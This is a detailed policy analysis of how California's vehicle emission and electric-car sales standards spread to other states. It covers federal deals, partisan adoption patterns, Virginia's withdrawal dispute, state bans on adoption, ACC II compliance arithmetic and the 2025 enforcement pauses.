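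- For model years 2009 to 2011 the limits would stay the same, but a company could average its sales across California and all the states that enforced the limits, instead of complying in each one.
- For model years 2012 to 2016, a car company that met the federal standards would count as having met California's.

CARB made these promises on the condition that EPA grant the waiver, that carmakers not contest it, and that they first suspend and then drop their lawsuits. General Motors (2009) agreed to those terms in a letter dated two days before the announcement. In return, it required California to make the changes in a way that would bind every state that had adopted its greenhouse-gas standards. The identicality requirement made this possible, because once CARB agreed to accept federal compliance, the other states had to accept it too.

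Under a bargain that California had struck, the adopting states gave up separate greenhouse-gas limits for five model years but kept their LEV standards and ZEV mandates. In exchange, limits similar to those they had been unable to enforce took effect nationwide. The California Attorney General's *Brown Signs on to Agreement for Nationwide Adoption of California's Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2009) described the result as the whole country adopting California's standards, at about 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, four years earlier than federal law required. The average at the time of the agreement was 25.1 miles per gallon. The Environmental Defense Fund's *President Forges Common Ground with Diverse Regional Interests on Climate Security* called the federal standards for 2016 comparable to California's. California then amended its rules as it had promised, according to TransportPolicy.net's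 *California*.

The parties extended the arrangement in July 2011. The California Air Resources Board (2011) promised to propose that federal compliance would again count as compliance with its own greenhouse-gas limits in every adopting state, this time for model years 2017 to 2025. The promise covered federal standards "substantially as described" in a notice of that month, even if EPA amended them after 2012. CARB also offered to let manufacturers that did better than the federal greenhouse-gas standards required in model years 2018 to 2021 use the surplus to reduce part of their ZEV obligation for the following year. This concession meant that adopting states would get fewer electric cars than they otherwise would have under California's rules.

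In return, the companies promised not to challenge California's standards for those years before any court or agency, including with the fuel-economy argument. CARB accepted a joint review of the later years' standards but reserved the right to contest whatever the federal agencies did as a result. EPA and the highway agency completed the federal standards in 2012, and California wrote the arrangement into ACC I.

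### How much the states' adoptions mattered

State adoptions were one of several causes of the 2009 deal on national auto standards. Jody Freeman's *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* (2011) attributes the deal to the coincidence of a new administration, an auto industry in crisis, a landmark Supreme Court decision, and general exhaustion after thirty years of fighting over fuel economy. The decision, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), established that EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The government was also bailing out part of the industry. A president who wanted federal greenhouse-gas standards therefore had the legal power and considerable leverage, whether or not states such as Pennsylvania and Oregon had adopted California's rules.

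In the letters, General Motors asked for relief from state-by-state averaging and for terms that would bind the other adopting states. It would have needed neither if California had been acting alone. The adoptions gave carmakers a reason to prefer a federal rule to a lawsuit they might win, and gave California something to trade.

The case that states moved national standards is stronger for the 1990s. EPA had no power to tighten car standards then, so carmakers could have kept the weaker federal limits until 2004. They volunteered to meet stricter limits because states had begun to adopt California's.

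Both deals also needed a willing federal government. EPA spent years brokering National LEV, and the White House brokered the 2009 deal on greenhouse gases. Neither deal required Congress to pass a law or made California's rules binding on other states. The national standards were separate federal rules that lasted several years. They were somewhat weaker than California's in the first case and comparable in the second. The states' bargaining position depended on EPA granting California a waiver, because the states couldn't enforce California's rules without one. If carmakers had been confident that EPA would refuse the waiver indefinitely, they would have had little reason to worry about a dozen more states adopting those rules.

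### How much of the car market the adopters cover

Published figures for the combined market share of California and the states that follow its rules have changed little in recent years, though they do not all measure quite the same thing. CARB reported 39.6% in December 2021, the Congressional Research Service reported 39.7% in May 2025, and the law firm Alston & Bird, in *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026), reported 40.7% as of April 2026.

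The 2021 figure is a share of new car sales in 2020. It covers California and sixteen states with LEV standards, but the standards had not yet started in three of those states. Nevada and Virginia planned to begin with model year 2025, and Minnesota had no confirmed date. Without those three, the share was 35.0%. CARB gave a lower share for the ZEV mandate, 33.7%, because Pennsylvania, Washington and Delaware had not adopted it. Five months later, CARB had added New Mexico to both totals and Washington to the ZEV total, which brought the LEV share to 40.1% and the ZEV share to 35.9%.

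The later figures are shares of new registrations. The Congressional Research Service reported 39.7% in the body of its 2025 paper and "more than 40%" in the summary, both from estimates by the California Air Resources Board (CARB). For its 2026 figure, CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Regulations* (2026) uses 2025 registrations by state and omits the District of Columbia, for which its source has no data. Registrations may also include cars that a survey of franchised dealers misses, such as those Tesla sells directly to buyers. A change of one percentage point between these sources is weak evidence of a change in adoption.

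Alston & Bird applies the 40.7% figure to the states that have adopted ACC II or California's truck rules. That can't be right for ACC II, because its adopters and California together had only about 30% of sales in 2020. The figure fits the larger group of states that have adopted any of California's car standards.

That larger group's share of sales has held steady at about 40%. No state joined between New Mexico's adoption in 2022 and the spring of 2026, so the small changes reflect data sources and where people bought cars. But the group includes states that adopted only the older rules. In May 2022, states with 35.9% of sales had a ZEV mandate in force or scheduled. The share for ACC II, which replaced that mandate, never rose much above 30%, even before any state paused enforcement.

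Counts of adopting states vary with the standards and jurisdictions included. The National Automobile Dealers Association, in *EPA's CARB Waivers*, counts eleven states that have adopted ACC II in whole or in part. Alston & Bird counts twelve, a difference that including the District of Columbia would explain. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave a total of seventeen in *Clean Car Rules* in 2022 because it was counting states that had adopted the earlier standards. Some totals also include California itself.

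Sources disagree about whether and when the District of Columbia adopted California's standards. Maryland's environment department says the District adopted them by law in 2008, starting with model year 2012, but CARB wrote in May 2022 that the District was still considering them. A legislature can decide to adopt the standards years before an agency writes the regulations that carmakers would have to follow, and lists differ in which step they count as adoption.

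The Congressional Research Service notes that Virginia's legal status in the program is in dispute. The governor announced in June 2024 that the state would leave at the end of that year, but the 2021 statute had not been repealed. Including Virginia raises the combined share by 2.3 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the 2021 and 2026 figures.

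## How adopting California's rules became a partisan choice

Republican governors once regularly helped spread California's car standards. Between 2004 and 2010, fourteen states adopted California's greenhouse-gas limits, six of them under Republican governors. The fourteen include Arizona and Florida, which later left. The five states that joined between 2018 and 2022 all had Democratic governors. California's own rules have also had support from both parties. CARB adopted the LEV program in 1990 under Governor George Deukmejian and the greenhouse-gas limits in 2004 under Arnold Schwarzenegger, both Republicans.

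### Party control when each state adopted

| State | What it adopted | Governor | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | LEV program, 1992 | Mario Cuomo, Democrat | Divided |
| Massachusetts | LEV program, 1992 | William Weld, Republican | Democratic |
| New Jersey | Greenhouse-gas limits, 2004–2010 | Jim McGreevey, Democrat | Democratic Assembly, tied Senate |
| Connecticut | Same | John Rowland, Republican | Democratic |
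| Washington | Same | Christine Gregoire, Democrat | Democratic |
| Vermont | Same | Jim Douglas, Republican | Democratic |
| New York | Same | George Pataki, Republican | Divided |
| Maine | Same | John Baldacci, Democrat | Democratic |
| Rhode Island | Same | Donald Carcieri, Republican | Democratic |
| Massachusetts | Same | Mitt Romney, Republican | Democratic |
| Oregon | Same | Ted Kulongoski, Democrat | Divided |
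| Pennsylvania | Same | Ed Rendell, Democrat | Republican |
| Maryland | Same | Martin O'Malley, Democrat | Democratic |
| Arizona | Same | Janet Napolitano, Democrat | Republican |
| Florida | Same | Charlie Crist, Republican | Republican |
| Delaware | Same | Jack Markell, Democrat | Democratic |
| Colorado | First California standards, 2018–2022 | John Hickenlooper, Democrat | Divided |
| Virginia | Same | Ralph Northam, Democrat | Democratic |
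| Minnesota | Same | Tim Walz, Democrat | Divided |
| Nevada | Same | Steve Sisolak, Democrat | Democratic |
| New Mexico | Same | Michelle Lujan Grisham, Democrat | Democratic |

Vermont and Maine also adopted the LEV program in the 1990s. Vermont had a Democratic governor, Howard Dean, for nearly the whole decade, while Maine had first a Republican, John McKernan, and then an independent, Angus King.

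Republicans were already less supportive than Democrats in the 1990s, but the parties did not vote as blocs. Two of the three governors whose states petitioned for a region-wide California program in 1993, McKernan and Weld, were Republicans. Of the four states that opposed the petition the next year, three had Republican governors and one, Delaware, had a Democrat, Tom Carper.

Interest in California's standards also reached further into the middle of the country in the 2000s than it does now. According to the campaign site *States Are Embracing Clean Cars*, Montana's 2007 climate plan recommended the standards, and Utah, then under a Republican governor, listed them among the measures for meeting its emission target. An Iowa bill to copy them died in committee in 2009. None of the three states adopted the rules.

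Regulators made the decision in most states, so the governor's party mattered more than the legislature's. Regulators in Colorado and Minnesota adopted California's standards while Republicans held the state senate, and Pennsylvania's did so while Republicans held both chambers.

ACC II divided the states more sharply by party. Democrats controlled both legislative chambers in every state that adopted it. According to the adoption dates in Apadula's survey, Vermont's Phil Scott was the only Republican governor in office when his state adopted it. Massachusetts completed its adoption in March 2023, less than three months after Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, left office. But Democrats also held the governorship and both chambers in Connecticut, Maine and Minnesota in 2023, and none of the three adopted ACC II.

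Part of this change comes from Democratic gains in the Northeast. Five of the six Republican governors who adopted the greenhouse-gas limits led northeastern states, and by 2023 most of those states had elected Democrats. Republicans might therefore have disappeared from the list even if none had changed their minds. States joining for the first time are a better test of whether Republican views changed. Republicans governed more than half of the states throughout 2018 to 2022, but no state first joined the program under a Republican governor in those years.

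### Arizona and Florida leave in 2012

Arizona's rules included the ZEV mandate and were to apply to ordinary pollutants from model year 2012 and to greenhouse gases from model year 2013. By Apadula's account, the state repealed them by formal rulemaking four years after adopting them, when the program had barely begun. Florida repealed its LEV standards by administrative action in February 2012.

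Arizona dropped California's rules after Jan Brewer, a Republican, succeeded Napolitano, a Democrat, as governor in 2009. In Florida, one Republican governor reversed another. Crist had made climate policy a theme of his governorship, but his successor, Rick Scott, took office in 2011 with a program of cutting regulation.

Leaving also made little difference to the two states on greenhouse gases, because the 2009 settlement had in effect replaced California's limits with federal ones through model year 2016.

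### Virginia's 2021 law

Virginia joined the states that follow California's standards by passing a statute, H.B. 1965. The House of Delegates passed the bill 55 to 44, according to the advocacy group Environment Virginia, and the Senate passed it 21 to 15, according to the Augusta Free Press. Democrats held 55 seats in the House and 21 in the Senate, so the totals match a party-line vote. Governor Northam signed the bill in March 2021.

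The bill had one supporter that Republicans usually listen to, the Virginia Automobile Dealers Association. The dealers expected a sales quota to bring more electric models to Virginia, because carmakers decide which states get them. The quota also looked modest. ECOS's *Virginia Poised to Adopt California Auto Emissions Standards* put it at 8% of new sales in model year 2025, and an amendment let each manufacturer meet up to 18% of its obligation with banked credits.

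Virginia's Air Pollution Control Board adopted California's ACC I in December 2021, about a month before Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, became governor. California adopted ACC II in August 2022, and Virginia Republicans tried repeatedly to repeal the state's 2021 Clean Cars law. News From The States' *Virginia House votes to repeal Clean Cars law* reported that the Republican-controlled House voted 52 to 48 for repeal in 2023, along party lines. The Democratic Senate blocked that bill, and a Senate committee killed another attempt in January 2024.

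After failing in the legislature, Youngkin announced on June 5, 2024, that Virginia would return to the federal standards at the end of the year. He relied on an opinion that Attorney General Jason Miyares, also a Republican, had issued the day before.

### Whether Virginia's governor could leave without a repeal

The dispute is about three sentences in the Code of Virginia's *Low-emissions and zero-emissions vehicle standards* (2021). In the first, the board "may adopt by regulation and enforce" emission standards for any model year under section 177. In the second, it "shall promulgate final regulations for an Advanced Clean Cars Program" with both LEV and ZEV rules. In the third, it "shall periodically amend" those regulations to keep them consistent with the Clean Air Act.

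Virginia Attorney General Miyares argued in *AGO 24-017* (2024) that "may" gives the board a choice and that the two "shall" sentences apply only once the board has chosen to adopt. The board had chosen ACC I, and its regulation cited the sections of California's code that contained it. California had put the new LEV and ZEV standards in different sections and set the old standards to expire. On this reading, Virginia would have no California standards after 2024, and the board did not have to adopt new ones.

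Miyares's office had held the opposite view two years earlier. Inside Climate News' *Youngkin Pledges to Decouple Virginia from California Vehicle Emissions Standards* quotes an August 2022 email in which an assistant attorney general wrote that Virginia was "bound" by the law unless it was amended or repealed. State officials had also told the board in December 2021 that its rule "automatically updates" when California's does. Miyares replied that California's rules had changed and that his office had since analyzed the question in depth.

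Someone can accept the point about "may" and still dispute the conclusion. Hall-Sizemore, writing on a Virginia policy blog, agreed that the board had been free to decline California's standards, but pointed out that it did adopt them, which met the condition and triggered the duty to keep the regulations up to date. Miyares's answer depends on treating ACC II as a new program that needs a new choice, rather than an update to the old one. That answer looks strained because the legislature referred to "an Advanced Clean Cars Program" without a number.

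The administration's other argument is stronger but narrower. *California Air Resources Board (CARB) Advanced Clean Cars Program (ACC)* (Voyles 2024), a memorandum by Youngkin's secretary of natural resources, cited the two-year lead time in section 177. Virginia's board had not adopted ACC II two years before model year 2026, so the state could not enforce it for that year. If the state's rule did not update automatically, this argument is correct, because federal law makes no exception for a state whose officials should have acted sooner. But it covers only the model years for which the board had already missed the deadline, and the board missed those deadlines during Youngkin's term.

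Opponents called the exit unlawful. WYDaily's *Youngkin Says Virginia Won't Follow California's Clean Car Standards Anymore* (2024) reported that the Senate's majority leader, Scott Surovell, accused the governor of trying "to nullify laws by press conference". Opponents could point to Youngkin's earlier withdrawal from a regional carbon market for power plants, which he had also carried out through regulators after repeal bills failed. A judge later rejected that withdrawal, according to NRDC's *Judge Rejects Youngkin's Attack on the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*. It helped Youngkin on cars that the state could leave California's program by doing nothing, whereas it had to repeal a regulation in force to leave the carbon market.

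The identicality requirement forces an adopting state to keep updating its rules to stay in. A governor who controls the regulator can therefore end the state's participation by not updating them, even if the legislature would vote to continue.

A Senate committee rejected another bill to repeal the 2021 statute in January 2025, by 8 votes to 7, according to Open States (2024). The statute was still in Virginia's code in March 2026. By then Democrats had taken over the executive branch and gained seats in the House, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly "Hot Topic" Bills* (2026), so Virginia's regulators could adopt California's rules again without a new law. They would still have to respect the lead time, and could not enforce ACC II while its waiver remains cancelled.

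### Laws that forbid adoption in advance

Some states that had never adopted California's standards passed laws to prevent their adoption. Ohio acted first. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, signed H.B. 201 on December 28, 2023, and it took effect in March 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Ohio Law Bans State Adoption of California Emission Rules*. The law bars state agencies from adopting California's vehicle standards, and bars agencies, counties and townships from restricting the sale or use of a vehicle because of its energy source. The vote also concerned natural gas, because a late amendment let gas companies pass more of their costs on to customers, as the Washington Examiner's *Ohio Gov. Mike DeWine signs law to safeguard state from EV requirements* reported.

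Kentucky's S.B. 215 is narrower. As introduced, it would have barred state agencies from setting any emission standards for new vehicles or requiring anyone to buy or sell electric ones. A Senate committee replaced that text with a ban on standards identical to California's, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 215* (2024). The ban still covers ordinary tailpipe limits as well as sales quotas. The bill passed the Senate by 32 to 6 and the House by 80 to 17. Republicans held 31 Senate seats, so at least one Democrat voted for it. It became law on April 7, 2024, without the signature of Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat. A veto would have achieved little, since the legislature can override one by simple majority.

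Other states passed laws that protect gasoline cars, whether or not they mention California. SEMA, a trade association for makers of specialty car parts, promoted these as "ban the ban" laws. After Kansas enacted one under a Democratic governor, Laura Kelly, SEMA counted seven in two years. West Virginia followed in 2025. A similar bill in Alaska passed the House and cleared Senate committees but ran out of time, according to Autobody News' *Western State Auto Shop Operators Saw Several New Laws in 2024*.

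These bans bind governors and regulators, but a later legislature can repeal them. Most states that adopted California's standards did so by regulation, sometimes while the other party held part of the legislature. Under a ban, a Democratic governor of Kentucky or Ohio would first need the legislature's consent to do the same. Maine already followed California's older rules, but in 2024 its Democratic governor, Janet Mills, signed a bill that requires legislative approval for clean-car rules, the SEMA Action Network reported.

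In states that had already adopted the standards, repeal bills failed. Apadula lists as dead a Washington bill to end the state's duty to follow California, two Maryland bills to delay ACC II until model year 2030, and two New Mexico measures, a bill against ZEV quotas and a resolution asking regulators to withdraw theirs. Three Minnesota bills were still pending at the time of the survey, in a legislature controlled by Democrats. Few states have switched by statute, because the bans passed in states that were unlikely to adopt the standards and the repeals failed where Democrats held at least one chamber.

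### Research on party and policy copying

California's car rules are only one program, and a partisan pattern among twenty states could be a coincidence. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examined whether party now predicts copying in general. It used the adoption dates of 602 state policies in the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from guns to education. Most of the policies came from a political science database, and 53 came from economics papers that had studied their effects.

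For each policy and year, they estimated the chance that each state without the policy would adopt it. The main predictor was whether similar states had already done so, with separate measures for geography, for population and economy, for presidential vote, and for party control of the state government. Each measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that similar states have adopted the policy about as often as chance would predict. For example, if sixteen states have a policy, a state's geographic score is about 0 when five of its fifteen nearest neighbors have adopted it and almost 1 when ten have.

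The scores share one scale, so we can compare the effects. Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s (a coefficient of 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36). The coefficient for similar presidential voting rose from 0.10 in the 1970s to 0.24 in the 1990s and 0.48 in the 2010s. Party control had no consistent effect before 2000, but in the 2010s it was the strongest predictor, at 0.64, for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. For states with divided government, adoption by other divided states did not predict whether a state would adopt.

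By these coefficients, a state that scores 1 instead of 0 on party control has about 1.9 times the odds of adopting. In recent decades the average chance of adopting a given policy in a given year was about 5%, and that difference in party control would raise it to about 9%. For geography the multiplier is about 1.5. Party is an important influence, but far from a complete explanation.

One possible reason is that voters in Democratic and Republican states have come to want different things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by controlling for survey measures of voters' policy views and for migration between states. In the most recent period, the coefficient for presidential voting fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the coefficient for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They conclude that the pressure comes largely from parties rather than voters.

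A second test supports these findings. When a state moved from divided to one-party government after 1990, it became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that fit the new majority's leaning than one that leaned the other way. Before 1990, such a change had no partisan effect. This is the paper's only causal estimate. The others describe which states tend to follow which, but they don't show that one state influenced another, since two states may adopt the same law because the same lobbyist visited both.

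They also simulated the spread of a hypothetical policy introduced by California in 2000. With the model's coefficients for the 1990s, the policy spreads through the West and to some states that resemble California in other ways, such as Florida. With the coefficients for the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Arizona and Utah become less likely to adopt it. The real car standards followed a similar course, and the two states that left in 2012 were Arizona and Florida. The match is suggestive, but the model cannot explain those exits because its data cover adoptions but not repeals.

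Policies also spread faster than they used to. The share that reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years has grown, though the share that reached more than 20 has not. If each adoption encourages the next, it now seems to do so mainly among states governed by the same party.

### Other explanations for the split

Smog and eligibility explain much of the adoption in the 1990s. The early adopters were northeastern states with ozone problems, and governors of both parties wanted cleaner cars. But air quality does not explain which states have joined since. Texas, where Houston and Dallas have some of the worst ozone in the country, has never adopted California's standards, while Minnesota adopted them with much cleaner air. Eligibility does not explain the difference either. Virginia was eligible throughout its dispute, as Miyares's opinion acknowledged, and Ohio and Kentucky also contain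 areas that have failed the federal ozone limit.

Car dealers have influence in every state legislature, but when Virginia's dealers changed their position, the parties still voted against each other. The dealers' association supported the 2021 law, then backed Youngkin's exit in June 2024, saying that demand for electric cars had not grown as expected. A Senate committee still killed the repeal bill in January 2025. In Minnesota, dealers opposed the standards from the start and sued unsuccessfully in 2022 to block them.

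The car and oil industries explain the change less well, because carmakers also fought the standards in the 1990s, when Weld's administration in Massachusetts was defending them in court. Oil production doesn't reliably predict which states adopt the standards either. New Mexico and Colorado are major oil producers, and both adopted ACC II, while legislators in Wyoming, which depends on fossil fuels, proposed a resolution in 2023 to phase out sales of new electric cars by 2035.

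The strongest alternative explanation to partisanship is that the rules themselves changed. A governor who adopted them in 2005 was agreeing to cleaner gasoline cars and a small quota of electric ones, but by 2023 adoption meant ending sales of new gasoline cars. Apadula attributes the backlash mainly to the 100% requirement, and the timing fits, since Ohio and Kentucky passed their bans within two years of California's adoption of ACC II. Some Democrats objected too. In May 2025, 35 House Democrats voted for the resolution to cancel the waiver for ACC II, according to NADA (2025), the national car dealers' association.

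But the partisan split is older than the 100% requirement. Arizona and Florida left a decade before California adopted it. Virginia's 2021 vote was already close to party-line, on a program that required 8% electric cars, and four of the five newcomers had joined before ACC II was even a final proposal. ACC II seems to have turned Republican reluctance into active opposition and made some Democratic states hesitate. The earlier division between the parties fits the broader trend that DellaVigna and Kim found across hundreds of unrelated policies.

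## Why several adopting states paused the electric-vehicle sales rules

Between late 2023 and mid-2025, seven states (not counting Virginia) that follow California's car standards declined, delayed or stopped enforcing its electric-vehicle sales rules. Six of the seven had Democratic governors. The states that paused said manufacturers could not reach the targets, chargers were too scarce, or the new federal administration had disrupted the market. The nominal targets were far above actual sales, but manufacturers could meet much of the first year's quota without selling more electric cars.

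### How the quota binds a manufacturer

ACC II gives each manufacturer its own quota in each adopting state. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Regulation Order* sets it at 35% for model year 2026, 43% for 2027, 51% for 2028, 59% for 2029 and 68% for 2030, rising in steps to 100% in 2035. The percentage normally applies to the manufacturer's average deliveries two to four model years earlier, so the 2026 quota depends on deliveries from 2022 to 2024. An electric car with a range of at least 200 miles counts as one vehicle. Plug-in hybrids also count, but can fill only a fifth of the quota.

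A manufacturer that sells too few electric cars can make up the difference in several ways:

- It can bank surplus vehicles from one year and use them in any of the next four, or buy another manufacturer's surplus.
- It can pool, which means moving its own surplus from one ACC II state to another. Pooled vehicles can fill 25% of the 2026 quota, falling to 5% in 2030 and nothing after that.
- It can convert credits left over from ACC I, at 2.1 old credits per vehicle, to fill 15% of each quota through 2030.
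- It can count some electric cars that it sold in the two model years before the rule began. These can fill 15% of the quota in each of the first three years.
- It can fill another 10% if it sells enough hydrogen cars in any ACC II state, and 5% through measures such as discounted cars for ride-sharing programs in poor neighborhoods.

A manufacturer that is still short has three more model years to make up the deficit, so a 2026 deficit would not bring a penalty until after model year 2029. California's *Health and Safety Code section 43211* caps the fine at $5,000 per missing credit, and ACC II counts each missing vehicle as four credits, so the maximum is $20,000 per vehicle. CARB confirmed that figure in Automotive News' *California Air Resources Board defends ZEV mandate, rejects allocation ‘doomsday scenario’*, but said it would seek such fines only for deliberate and fraudulent violations.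 Adopting states run their own enforcement. Vermont regulators had never taken an enforcement action under California's car rules, according to the Vermont Agency of Natural Resources' *Agency of Natural Resources Responses to Questions* (2025).

### A worked example for Vermont

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 cars a year in Vermont, and 12% of them are electric or plug-in hybrid. That was roughly the state's average in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *Vermont’s Governor Delays Electric Car Mandates, Part of State’s Climate Plan*. If the manufacturer uses every allowance in full, its position for model year 2026 looks like this:

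| Item | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Quota (35% of 10,000) | 3,500 |
| Electric and plug-in cars sold (12%) | 1,200 |
| Shortfall before allowances | 2,300 |
| Pooled surplus from other states (25% of quota) | 875 |
| Converted ACC I credits (15%) | 525 |
| Early sales (15%) | 525 |
| Hydrogen cars (10%) | 350 |
| Community programs (5%) | 175 |
| Total allowances | 2,450 |
| Surplus after allowances | 150 |

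Without any allowances, the manufacturer's shortfall of 2,300 vehicles would eventually cost it up to $46 million at California's rate. If it used every allowance, it would need to sell only 1,050 electric cars, or 10.5% of its sales, and it already sells more. Vermont's regulators made the same calculation for legislators and rounded the result to 11% (Ritzer and Stevens, 2025, *House Transportation Testimony*).

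Few manufacturers could use every allowance. Most sell no hydrogen cars, and pooling requires a surplus in another state with the same 35% quota. If the manufacturer in the example could use only its old credits and early sales, it would still be 1,250 vehicles short.

The manufacturer in the example could also use its old credits faster. ACC II lets a manufacturer add up a tenth of its quotas for 2026 to 2030 and use that many converted credits whenever it likes. In the example this comes to 2,560 vehicles, which would cover the whole 2026 shortfall but leave almost nothing for the next four years. Based on 2023 balances, all but one manufacturer had enough old credits to use the full 15% in Vermont every year through 2030, according to the Vermont Agency of Natural Resources' *Responses from Agency of Natural Resources to questions* (2025).

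Estimates of the effective 2026 requirement differ so much largely because they depend on how quickly a manufacturer chooses to use its old credits. Reichmuth (2025), in *What the Auto Industry Isn't Telling You About California's Clean Vehicle Rules*, put the requirement at 9% to 30% of a manufacturer's sales in California. Reichmuth works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which supports the rule, but the calculation set out in the regulation gives the same range.

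But the allowances shrink quickly. By 2030, using all of them would reduce the quota only from 68% to about 44%. Manufacturers therefore had little basis for calling the 2026 target impossible, but had better reason to worry about the targets a few years later.

### Why 22% meant about 8%

The previous quota, under ACC I, was 22% for model year 2025, so 35% might look like a moderate increase. But the 22% was a share of credits, not cars, and one car could earn several credits. The California Code of Regulations' *Cal. Code Regs. Tit. 13, § 1962.2* gives the formula for a fully electric car:

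Credits = 0.01 × range in miles on a city driving test + 0.50, up to a maximum of 4

A car with a 225-mile range therefore earned 2.75 credits. A manufacturer selling 10,000 cars owed 2,200 credits, which it could earn by selling 800 of these cars, or 8% of its sales. Inside Climate News also put Vermont's actual target for 2025 at about 8%, but attributed the reduction to credits from earlier years, other states and other manufacturers. Such credits would reduce the required share below 8%. An older CARB projection, cited in *California*, put electric cars and plug-in hybrids at about 15% of new cars in the state in 2025. Longer ranges have since reduced the number of cars needed to earn the same credits.

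ACC II counts each electric car once, so the quota in actual cars rose from about 8% to 35% before allowances.

### Connecticut and Maine decline ACC II

The first two states to abandon ACC II, Connecticut and Maine, did so before it applied to them. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, withdrew the proposed rule in November 2023 because it lacked the votes to pass a legislative committee that reviews regulations. Maine's Board of Environmental Protection voted against ACC II in March 2024, and some members said elected legislators should make such a decision.

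Both states kept part of California's program but lost their electric-car quotas. The sales requirement in the older rules, ACC I, expired after model year 2025, as the carmakers' main lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), pointed out to CARB. A state that kept only those rules therefore had no quota from 2026 on.

### The pauses of 2025

The other five states had already adopted ACC II and California's truck rule, Advanced Clean Trucks. They did not repeal either rule but promised to temporarily stop enforcing some or all of them.

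| State | Date in 2025 | Car rule | Truck rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | April 4 | No penalties for model years 2027 and 2028, with an exception | No penalties for 2027, and none for 2028 unless the state publishes a needs assessment |
| Massachusetts | April (trucks), May 23 (cars) | Two-year pause, model years 2026 and 2027 | Two-year pause, model years 2025 and 2026 |
| Vermont | May 13 | Paused through the end of 2026 | Same |
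| Oregon | May 15 | Not part of the order | Paused for model years 2025 and 2026 |
| Washington | June 6 | Parts paused for six months, later extended to June 6, 2026 | Same |

The case for a pause was stronger for trucks. In Massachusetts, New York and Oregon, truck makers were refusing to supply dealers with diesel trucks until they had sold or ordered an electric one, a practice known as ratioing. Vermont's regulators heard about it from their counterparts in those states and from dealers. The truck rule was also less flexible, because CARB did not move to let manufacturers pool truck credits across states until 2025, according to CCJ's *CARB to allow ZEV credit transfers across states, classes*.

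Massachusetts and Oregon both gave ratioing as a reason. OPIS's *Maryland and Massachusetts Postpone Zero-Emission Mandate for Trucks* reported that Massachusetts offered relief only to manufacturers that kept supplying combustion trucks. Oregon's environment director, Leah Feldon, wrote that ratioing was reducing the supply of new trucks, according to FleetOwner's *CARB states are getting cold feet, delaying ACT* (2025).

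For cars, the problem was mostly a predicted shortfall in electric sales. Maryland's quota was due to start at 43%, a year later than Vermont's, but barely 13% of new cars sold in the state were electric (Southern Maryland Chronicle, *Moore issues executive order that could delay EV sales penalties*, 2025). Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, delayed the penalties after pressure from dealers, according to E&E News' *Maryland delays penalties for noncompliance with clean car rules*. His order, *Ensuring Success with Advanced Clean Cars II and Advanced Clean Trucks* (State of Maryland, 2025), directed regulators to ease burdens "created by the current federal Administration", citing tariffs in particular. The state could still collect penalties if manufacturers with at least 40% of the Maryland market agreed to them, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

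Massachusetts paused the car rule the day after the Senate voted for a resolution to cancel the waiver. Governor Maura Healey said carmakers needed time to invest in factories and supply chains. MassDEP (2025), the state's environment agency, said manufacturers could still earn credits during the pause and use them later. Washington's pause began on the day Congress sent the resolution to the president. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Manufacturer guidance update* gave "recent federal actions" as the reason for the pause.

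Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, the only Republican among the five, blamed a shortage of chargers, immature truck technology and federal disruption. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Scott had also cited carmakers' warnings that they might limit deliveries of gasoline cars. State regulators knew of no carmaker that was doing so, although at least one had threatened to.

ACC II also made this tactic less useful. The quota normally depends on deliveries two to four years earlier, so selling fewer gasoline cars in 2026 would not reduce the 2026 quota unless the manufacturer switched permanently to a formula that uses current sales. However, a manufacturer whose deliveries had fallen by at least 30% in a year could use current sales for that year alone.

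The claim of a charger shortage was weak, at least for 2026. Ritzer and Stevens had shown legislators that Vermont had 56 medium-speed charging plugs for every 1,000 electric vehicles, well above the 40 that a federal laboratory recommends. Massachusetts also had 56. California had 22 and New Jersey 15, and neither joined the spring pauses. When legislators asked for evidence of a shortage, Vermont's natural resources secretary, Julie Moore, said the order reflected the governor's "lived experience in his Ford Lightning". But a ratio based on the existing fleet can't show whether a rural state has chargers where people need them or could build enough for a much larger fleet. Vermont had also been counting on $16 million in federal money for 11 new stations, but the Trump administration had frozen the money.

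None of the five orders repealed a state's rule. The orders have mattered less since Congress cancelled the waiver in June 2025. In June 2026 Alston & Bird still listed Washington, Vermont and Oregon among the states backing away from enforcement, while Maryland was keeping its copy of the rules up to date. Even if a court restored the waiver, some quotas would not return immediately, because Massachusetts has promised relief through model year 2027 and Maryland through 2028.

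### Whether Maryland started a "deregulatory cascade"

Craig Segall, who once led the CARB team that wrote the electric-vehicle mandates, told The Banner in June 2025 that "Maryland really led the deregulatory cascade that got us here." In this account, industry lobbyists pressed several states to weaken their targets, and Governor Moore gave in first. Oregon and Vermont followed, and lobbyists then used those decisions to persuade Democrats in Congress to vote against California's rules.

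Lobbyists could not have used the pauses in Vermont and Oregon to win over the 35 House Democrats who voted to cancel the ACC II waiver. The House passed the resolution on May 1, and the two states announced their pauses about two weeks later. Only Maryland had paused its car rule before the vote. According to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 88*, a House member had introduced the resolution on April 2, two days before Maryland's order.

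Those 35 Democratic votes were not decisive either. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 1, 2025* (2025) recorded 211 Republicans and 35 Democrats in favor and 164 Democrats against, so the resolution would still have passed, 211 to 199, if all 35 had voted no.

The 35 House Democrats who voted against California's car pollution rule came from nineteen states, fourteen of which had not adopted ACC II. None came from Maryland. *35 House Dems vote to kill California car pollution rule* (Brugger, 2025) lists members from Michigan and Ohio, where carmakers are major employers, and from Texas, an oil state. These members had reasons to oppose the rule regardless of what Maryland did.

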